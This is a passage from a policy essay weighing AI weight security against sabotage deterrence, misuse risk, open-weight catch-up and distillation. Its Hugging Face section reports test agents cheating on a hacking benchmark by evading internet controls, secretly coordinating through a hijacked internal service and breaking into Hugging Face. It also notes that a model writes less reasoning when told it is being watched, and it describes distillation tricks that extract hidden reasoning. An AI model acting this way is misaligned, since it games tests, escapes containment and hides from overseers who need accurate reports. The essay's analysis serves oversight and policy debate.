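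A leader could also offer to share other discoveries if a laggard gives up one dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager model this pact in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Theft could spoil it by closing the gap, because the laggard would then have little to gain from the pact.

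### States that sabotage each other's projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* that relies partly on AI projects being open to attack. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks likely to produce superintelligence, because a state that had it alone could overpower everyone else. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but it relies on prevention rather than retaliation. A state that sees a threatening project would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

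The plan requires that states can observe and sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore don't want governments to harden projects against sabotage, and they propose AI-assisted inspections. But they also want to keep the weights of dangerous models from terrorists and rogue insiders, so they favor security good enough to stop such actors. They think security that could stop a superpower is both implausible and escalatory. On RAND's scale, they are roughly arguing for SL3 and against SL5.

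In practice the line is hard to draw, since a cap on outgoing traffic slows down a criminal and a Chinese intelligence officer equally. But weight security doesn't protect a project from attacks on its data centres or its hardware supply. A rival can cut a data centre's power or bomb its cooling plant even if it can't copy any files. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the largest data centres produce too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

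Better security would hide some of what spies can now see. Hendrycks and Khoja note that lax security at most laboratories leaves their information open to well-resourced nations, and warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic. Inspections could replace the spying, and the MAIM plan relies on threats of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a state can't make a credible threat unless it can tell when its rival has crossed a line, and it can't tell until the rival has let inspectors in.

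In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spying to monitor a rival's progress can easily become stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. He adds that states may watch the wrong things. Counting chips and data centres would not have revealed the algorithmic advances behind R1, the cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised American officials in January 2025.

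Theft could serve as mild sabotage, because it narrows the gap that frightens the weaker state. A commenter made this point under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and the article itself notes that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Stealing a model is better than bombing a data centre. For someone who expects nobody to control superintelligence, though, theft has the opposite effect to sabotage, because it advances a second project instead of delaying the first.

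It is doubtful that deterrence would work at all. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi argues that it needs common knowledge. Each government must believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival will attack to stop it, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it bet, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. thezvi worries most about a real threat that the other side doesn't believe. He also points to the immense rewards for secretly breaking any deal, and doubts that a few months of sabotage would achieve much, particularly once AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors.

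MIRI cites some evidence on that last point. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but never stopped either. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project. They argue that a state that has to defend against sabotage has less to spend on research, and that if it protects its project anyway, it reveals its intentions to others.

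### When the harm would exceed the months saved

In Levin's central case, cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% adds about seven months to the leader's expected lead. To compare this with the moat effect, suppose that AI spending rises in proportion to the developer's expected earnings and each doubling of spending brings superintelligence forward by a little over three months, as in the estimate for American and Chinese laboratories.

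| Share of the prize a winner keeps after a theft | Rise in spending from better security | Superintelligence comes sooner by | Share of the added lead needed for caution to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12% | 0.5 months | 7% |
| 50% | 29% | 1.2 months | 16% |
| None | 100% | 3.3 months | 45% |

A company whose model a foreign state steals is probably near the top row, where Anthropic's six-week delay of its training run would more than cancel the half-month acceleration. A government that wants sole possession of superintelligence is near the bottom. It would have to use almost half of its added lead to go slower just to cancel the acceleration, and a government frightened enough to double its spending may not do that. If the leader would never slow down, the added lead provides no extra time, and even the top row is a net loss of time.

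The uncertainty argument is harder to support. In Levin's central case, the stolen model lets Y reach superintelligence in month 40 instead of month 58. The theft would therefore delay Y only if having the model calmed Y so much that it then worked at less than 69% of its previous speed. X, which is ahead, would also have to race less after Y stole its best model. That could happen if X mainly feared what Y might do in desperation, but it seems unlikely.

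For deterrence, the answer depends on how long sabotage can delay a project. If the delay is three months, weight security gains more time than it loses, even if it ruins deterrence completely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage can delay a project by some years. If deterrence would delay superintelligence by three years, weight security does more harm than good if it lowers the chance that deterrence works by more than 20 percentage points. Encrypting weights and limiting who can copy them seems unlikely to lower it that much while the data centres stay visible and within reach, but moving the whole project into a secret bunker easily could.

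Better security could also raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models. A government should therefore have some other assurance to offer such a power before it makes its weights very hard to steal.

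## Weighing the harm and the warning that come before superintelligence

A stolen model can do damage long before anyone builds superintelligence. Without its developer's safeguards, it may help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Some people who doubt that anyone can control superintelligence see this as another reason to guard the weights. Others think the harm is minor compared with extinction and might frighten governments into acting.

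### What a small group could do with a stolen model

One of Habryka's opponents strongly disagreed that a small group that stole a model would need too much compute to do serious harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only the instructions, which take very little compute to produce, and doesn't need the model after that. Even brief access could therefore give a reckless state or a rich group great power.

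The opponent seems to be right about cost. At the running cost RAND gives, a million tokens of answers, enough to fill several long books, would cost less than $5. A thief also needs machines that can hold the model. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $800,000 at 2025 prices, though a group could rent them for much less. These figures don't settle whether today's models give good enough instructions, but the opponent claimed only that they already help somewhat.

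The evidence about hacking is better. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. They didn't have to steal the model, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The security firm Irregular tested another open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once and refused none of the tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, so a criminal would still gain a lot by stealing the better model.

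Open-weight models also help defenders. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.AI's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real organisations' networks. But when a model is stolen, only the thief gains access, and defenders can still use the original only if its developer lets them.

Biological attacks are much rarer, and most have failed. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, discusses a group that came closer to succeeding, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected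 thousands, far fewer than they intended. Past failures are reassuring only if future attackers are equally incompetent, and Nielsen worries that AI will make them more capable. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

Habryka didn't deny that such attacks could happen, but he gave them little weight compared with extinction. He thought some harm before superintelligence might even be "somewhat good", because it could rally people to stop AI development, though he was confused about the secondary effects.

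He is right about the relative size of the harms, since one percentage point of extinction risk means as many expected deaths as eight attacks that each kill ten million people. But a funder or legislator rarely has to choose between preventing such attacks and reducing extinction risk, because the same security measures keep weights from both terrorists and rival developers.

His opponent also pointed out that delaying superintelligence doesn't protect anyone from the misuse of weaker models. Suppose leaked copies create a 1% chance each year of an attack with mass casualties. The risk is about 3% over three years but, unless defences improve, 26% over a 30-year halt. Anyone who wants a long halt has more reason to worry about misuse than someone who expects superintelligence in three years.

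### Nielsen's case that power is the danger

Habryka and his opponent disagreed in part about whether AI systems or people would do the killing. Nielsen thinks this matters less than how much destructive power exists. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today. If one is possible, superintelligence might quickly discover what people would have taken centuries to find, or never found.

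On this view, a superintelligence that faithfully obeys its owner is still dangerous if the owner asks for a weapon. Nielsen expects armies, spy agencies and criminals to want versions that refuse less. If control fails, the systems themselves are a danger, but some owners would be dangerous even if it works, so the case for keeping weights out of the wrong hands doesn't depend on whether control succeeds.

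Nielsen might not be enthusiastic about weight security, though. He judges safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, and preventing theft partly makes the companies more powerful. He also expects that, unless one organisation comes to dominate everyone, other groups will eventually build superintelligence, so guarding one company's weights only gains time. He would want people to use that time for better governance and defences outside the companies, but he admits he doesn't see a complete path to safety.

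The weak point in Nielsen's argument is the recipe, which he can't show exists. He acknowledges that the case for existential risk rests partly on toy models. Someone who thinks defences will keep up with each new weapon can accept the rest of his argument and still not worry much about who holds the weights.

### Alexander's argument from first disasters

People usually let a new technology spread and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen accepts that this approach has worked for thousands of innovations but fears that superintelligence will move too fast for it. Alexander thinks the approach will work against the misuse of open-weight models, though not against an AI takeover.

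He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, often excessively. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face. He thinks calling for restrictions in advance uses up goodwill and usually fails, so he would do it only where reacting after the first disaster would be too late, as with a takeover by a superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, but wouldn't misjudge its chances as Japan did.

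Alexander expects smaller harms from AI misuse to come before catastrophic ones and serve as warnings. He reasons that AI will make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, so somebody's anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic and ban everything at that point. Hacking would likewise cause billions of dollars of damage before it caused a catastrophe, and the government would react in much the same way.

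He raises the best objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. That interval covers about nine doublings. If attempts come at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the interval lasts $T$ years, the chance of no attempt is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

The table uses invented rates.

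| Time for AI to double an attack's effectiveness | Chance of no attempt, at one every two years | Chance of no attempt, at two a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | Almost none |
| 2 months | 47% | 5% |
| 1 month | 69% | 22% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which moves us from the middle column to the right one. He adds that hacking alone should get people's attention. Both replies are reasonable, but the table's assumptions favor his argument. An attempt late in the interval might already kill many people. For an attempt to serve as a warning, investigators also have to find out that AI helped, and the government has to act before the next few doublings.

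His argument is weaker for stolen models than for published ones. It assumes that criminals' tools improve in small steps, but a theft can give them several steps at once. If the tools' effectiveness doubles every two months and the stolen model is six months ahead of anything criminals could download, their attacks suddenly become eight times as effective. If it doubles every month, they become 64 times as effective. The first disaster would then be larger, and the ban that followed would not affect the copies criminals already had.

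Alexander's main reason for waiting, to save political goodwill, also doesn't apply to theft. More than a hundred companies signed a letter in support of open weights, so a campaign against open weights would have powerful opponents. No such coalition opposes efforts to prevent theft, which cost money and slow research but need little political goodwill.

### Whether misuse is a better test than secrecy

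A writer in another forum discussion goes further than Alexander and thinks that regularly releasing open-weight models makes society safer. Many people will try to do harm with any public model, so society soon learns roughly how much harm it can do. A company's secret model may become far more dangerous without anyone outside knowing, and the company may never give it the worst instructions a criminal would. If that model is badly aligned, the damage could be much greater than anyone has prepared for.

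The writer recommends measuring when public models could do massive damage on their own, and checking which data centres they could already break into. The writer isn't recommending that anyone cause a disaster, and concedes that open models may be too far behind the best closed ones to give warning in time.

The warning we get from misuse seems a good reason to test models harder than companies do now, but a much weaker reason to tolerate leaks. Misuse shows what a model can do when people ask it to cause harm, but not what a more capable model would do unasked if it were trying to hide its aims. The public also learns from misuse only when many people have the model and some of them get caught. If one intelligence service steals the weights and uses them secretly, nobody else learns from it.

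### What happened at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident shows what a warning can accomplish without a leak. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, working as many separate agents, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service for installing software. They also turned that service into a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up work.

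To cheat on the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and looked for solutions there. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the programs that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026). Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they continued because they had read online that the graders would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

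OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced its involvement two days later. The company doesn't report that the agents copied any weights, but by then they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could do because it had the only copies.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology takes the episode as evidence that warnings come gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This counts somewhat against Alexander's expectation that a dangerous AI would give no sign, although he was writing about a superintelligence, which these agents were not.

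The warning was nearly missed, however. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, about seven weeks before the alert that led to the investigation. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But that monitoring checks the reasoning that models write down, and Astra writes less of it when told that someone is reading.

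The incident gives the forum writer some support too. When OpenAI later ran the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Ordinary customers might therefore never have seen the problem, but people with the weights could have run the model without those protections and found it sooner. Independent testers inside the company could have done the same without anyone else getting a copy of the weights.

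### What the warning changed

After the scare, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also tightened restrictions on access to model weights and required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this training or in tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a scare can lead to better weight security even when no weights leak.

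Politicians also reacted quickly. Two days after the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill had sponsors from both parties, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing, where senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead.

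The public was worried too. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and that more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. It's hard to say how much of this came from the incident, because an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the risk of extinction shortly before both polls. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people.

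None of this had produced a binding federal law by early December. The heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but it relied mainly on voluntary measures, and legislators still didn't agree on what a law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The most developed proposal may be the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But its sponsor introduced it in June, before the incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though Trump still opposes anything that would hold the industry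 back.

Open-weight models have faced even less restriction. Two weeks after the disclosure, the White House left them out of its voluntary scheme for testing advanced models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told the industry they might include open-weight models later. By November the government was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had not restricted the models themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

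China went somewhat further and drafted export controls on AI tools for creating malicious software. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its new open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that this lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still higher than its predecessor's score.

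Alexander could fairly answer that nobody died from the hacking and that his theory needs a real disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But if the hacking so far is too mild to bring restrictions, the harm that does bring them will have to be considerably worse, and stronger models will be in circulation by then.

### The price of a warning from a leak

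Governments can act on a warning from a model that has not been stolen. Nolan (2026) reports that by early August three companies, most recently Meta, had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Each company could still switch off or retrain its model. A law requiring such disclosures would provide more of these warnings without a model having to be stolen first.

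A leak might frighten people more, and someone who sees a halt as the only hope could think that worth the damage. But the leaked copies would also make the halt harder to sustain. If $h$ is the chance of a halt without the leak, $h'$ the chance after it, and $s$ the share of halts that the leaked copies would ruin, the leak helps only if

$$h'(1-s) > h$$

Suppose a halt has a 10% chance without the leak, and the leaked copies would ruin half of all halts. A disaster caused by the leak would then have to raise the chance of a halt above 20% for the leak to make a successful halt more likely. If the leaked model were old and weak, and its copies would ruin only one halt in twenty, the chance of a halt would only have to rise above about 10.5%.

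Warnings from weak models therefore involve much less harm, and the open-weight models already in circulation can provide them. A leak of one of the strongest models would do far more harm. It might also provide no warning at all if the thief were a foreign intelligence service, which would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

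## Allowing for open models that catch up

Even a developer whose weights are never stolen can lose its advantage if someone else publishes an equally good model. Security preserves the advantage only until then, so its value depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

### How far behind open models are

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the gap has stayed at about six months for several years and will probably remain there. Measurements from 2026 range from two to eight months, largely because they are based on different tests.

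Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, up from three in its study of January 2023 to October 2025. This standard is lenient, since an open model can meet it while probably still being slightly worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months.

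The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated a longer gap, placing the model about eight months behind the best American ones and level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

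The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on whether developers could have prepared for the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

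The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model upset American estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. Moonshot concedes in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it beats Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests listed.

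At hacking, however, Kimi K3 lagged behind the strongest models. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome and never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of them on average. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

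*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) makes the bolder claim that DeepSeek's September model matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks, though it admits to gaps in expert scientific work and in handling images. Given CAISI's result for V4 Pro, I expect a larger gap on tests DeepSeek didn't choose.

### What the gap leaves out

These figures compare publicly available models, but a thief could take a model on the day its training ends. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after release, the thief is nine months ahead of anyone who waited for the open model. Epoch gives unreleased models as one reason its figure may be too low. For an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2, nobody outside the company can measure the gap.

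The gap also depends on which closed model the thief takes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for known errors in research papers. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found 51.5% of them and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 found 51.9%, so on this task stealing Fable 5.1 would have gained a thief almost nothing over downloading GLM-5.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, more than six open-weight models found together.

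Finally, a measured gap shows how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, but a defender needs to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. These times are equal only if both kinds of model keep improving at the same steady pace. Epoch's average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from the first to the second. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview.

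Open models seem to take roughly six to eight months to catch up with models on sale, so Alexander's figure is about right or slightly low. They probably take longer to catch up with models that developers hold back.

### What is left for security to save

Suppose that stealing a model would advance a rival by 12 months, but someone will publish an equally good model in six months. The rival will then have such a model whether or not it stole one, so security can delay it by at most six months. The delay is shorter if the theft would have happened later. For example, preventing a theft four months from now would delay the rival by only two months.

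In Levin's central case, cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% saved about seven months. If an equally capable open model arrives in six months, the same reduction saves 2.4 months.

But nobody can be sure that an open equal will arrive. Let $u$ be the chance that one does, $w$ the wait for it, $m$ the months a thief would otherwise gain, and $p$ the chance of theft. If $w$ is shorter than $m$, then

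$$\text{expected months lost} = p\,\bigl(u\,w + (1-u)\,m\bigr)$$

The table uses Levin's 18 months and a six-month wait.

| Chance that someone publishes an equal model | Months a theft gains the rival, on average | Months saved by cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 4.8 |
| None | 18 | 7.2 |

Securing the weights can still help a developer that wants to go slowly, even though it delays a rival by less when open models catch up. On Levin's pessimistic figures, the rival needs 22 months without the model, 16 if it can download an equally capable one in month six, and 10 if it steals the original immediately. A leader working at half speed needs 16 months, so it loses its lead if an equally capable model is published, even without a theft. At two-thirds speed it needs 12 months, so it finishes before the rival only if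 nobody steals the model.

Open models weaken the case for security most when the thief is a criminal group. Such a group would never train its own model, so without open models it would be shut out permanently, and with them it only has to wait some months. They weaken the case less for a leading Chinese laboratory, because the best open models are Chinese and trail the frontier by about as much as the laboratory does. Levin's 18 months would then make sense only for an American model well ahead of anything on sale.

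### Why the gap may widen or narrow

The gap would widen if publishers stopped releasing weights once models reached a dangerous level. Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, and the policy researcher Anton Leicht, whom thezvi quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks states won't let anyone publish models that pose certain risks. If they are right, $u$ is high for today's models and low for the most dangerous ones, so open models reduce the value of security least for the models whose theft would do the most damage. However, thezvi expects open models to reach the level of Mythos within a year.

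Limited compute could also hold open models back, though so far it has done so less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot released its model less than six months later, and it scored only two points lower. Catching up takes less compute than leading, partly because the follower can learn from the leader's work.

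AI itself may help trailing developers keep up. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising the low-level programs that run models on chips. The American government might also narrow the gap. According to thezvi, the commerce secretary met several laboratories to discuss helping American open models match Chinese ones.

A developer in the lead that slows down for safety also lets open models catch up, even if its weights are secure. If it has a six-month lead and pauses alone for six months, an equally capable open model may be available by the time it resumes. Security can make a short pause safer, but a long one requires the publishers of open models to pause too.

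### Copying through the front door

Distillation also helps followers catch up. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives the scale of five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
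| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and the company used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

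Anthropic normally returns a coded reference instead of Claude's raw reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. They also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Other labs bought transcripts from resellers.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much each laboratory gained, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them. But Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than these produced large gains in its own experiments. The copied models don't inherit Claude's safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and suggests that K3's weak results at hacking fit the accusation.

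Restricting access seems to deter copying. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. But a lab that can't copy a model's skills through ordinary access has more reason to steal its weights.

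ChinaTalk's estimates, mentioned earlier, imply that ending distillation and similar learning would add four or five months to the American lead. Eliminating a 60% chance of theft would save less, 3.6 months, if an equally capable open model followed in six months. But each measure makes the other more effective. If ending distillation meant the open model took ten months to arrive instead of six, cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% would save four months instead of 2.4.

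### Whether six months is enough to prepare

Alexander thinks the takeover threat from open models is limited even if they are dangerous. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that if the closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

The argument fails if no closed model is aligned, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align one. An unaligned closed model may give bad warnings or sabotage the preparations, and it becomes dangerous six months before an equally capable open model does. For someone who expects control to fail everywhere, the closed models' lead only determines which dangerous system comes first.

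A weaker version of the argument still holds, because some preparation doesn't require a trustworthy superintelligence. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix software with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. People can check these fixes even if they wouldn't trust the model with anything larger. But the fixes have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

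Both versions depend on weight security, so Alexander's reason for staying calm about open models is also a reason to worry about theft. There are six months to prepare only if the closed model stays closed. Someone who steals it on its first day can retrain it and attack before anyone has prepared.

### Running a model and building its successor

Alexander worries less about openness than he once did, partly because he thinks users of open weights can't improve on them. In 2016, he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he and others assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with the algorithm could then become a leading laboratory.

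Taken literally, his claim is too strong. People often retrain open models, sometimes just to remove their refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 such models on Hugging Face. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers the more ambitious task of further training all the weights in DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei machines. But changing a model's behaviour, or making it better at some tasks, is much easier than building a stronger general model.

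He is right about that harder job for most users. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips just to run K3 efficiently. That many Nvidia H100s would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices, and training a successor takes far more.

The claim is least reassuring about rival laboratories, which have the chips and staff. They may even learn more from a published model than from a stolen one of the same quality, because the publisher may explain its methods. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash, for example, covers the model's design and much of how the company trained it. If K3 could do most of Moonshot's optimisation work, a competitor that downloads it can use it for the same work.

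### The dispute over publishing

The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights had more than 70 signatories by CBS News' count and more than a hundred by Alexander's. According to CBS News, the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to respond with a ban. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just relied on open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because closed models mistook the work for an attack and refused to help.

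Opponents answer that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of a ransomware gang that can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied separately that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. thezvi's summary in *AI #179 Part 2* adds that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open models. It wants chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, but testing both kinds of model still makes sense, because tests that delayed only closed models would shorten the gap between closed and open models.

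American bills have mostly spared open models. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed the Hugging Face incident, exempts them "three times over", by thezvi's reading. Nobody can switch off weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and he calls the exemption special treatment for models that are unsafe in exactly this respect. He still supports the bill as an obvious minimum. He is harsher about demands that broader laws exempt open models too, because he argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model whatever the government decides.

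American law can address only part of the problem, because China produces the best open models. The White House has considered restricting their use in the United States, and thezvi thinks the industry letter was a response to that. Amodei objects that such a ban wouldn't address the worst risks. He is right about theft and misuse, because a criminal or a foreign government could still download the models. How long a secured American model stays ahead of open models depends partly on what the Chinese government lets Chinese companies publish.

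### Guarding weights while accepting publication

Wanting strict security for closed models is consistent with accepting open ones, as long as the open ones stay behind. A careful developer with the best model keeps a six-month lead if open models are six months behind, but loses that lead if its model is stolen.

The position fails if published models are as strong as the guarded ones, since a thief then has nothing to gain. It is also hard to hold for someone who mainly hopes for a long halt, because publishing a model just short of the forbidden level would damage the halt in the same way as a leak and put the weights in far more hands. Such a person can accept today's open models only if they are well below that level.

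Open models make theft matter less only if someone publishes a model as capable as the stolen one. It is reasonable to assume this will happen for most models on sale, but much less safe for a model that its developer withholds as too dangerous, because other developers may withhold theirs for the same reason.

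## Choosing how much security to buy, and what it leaves exposed

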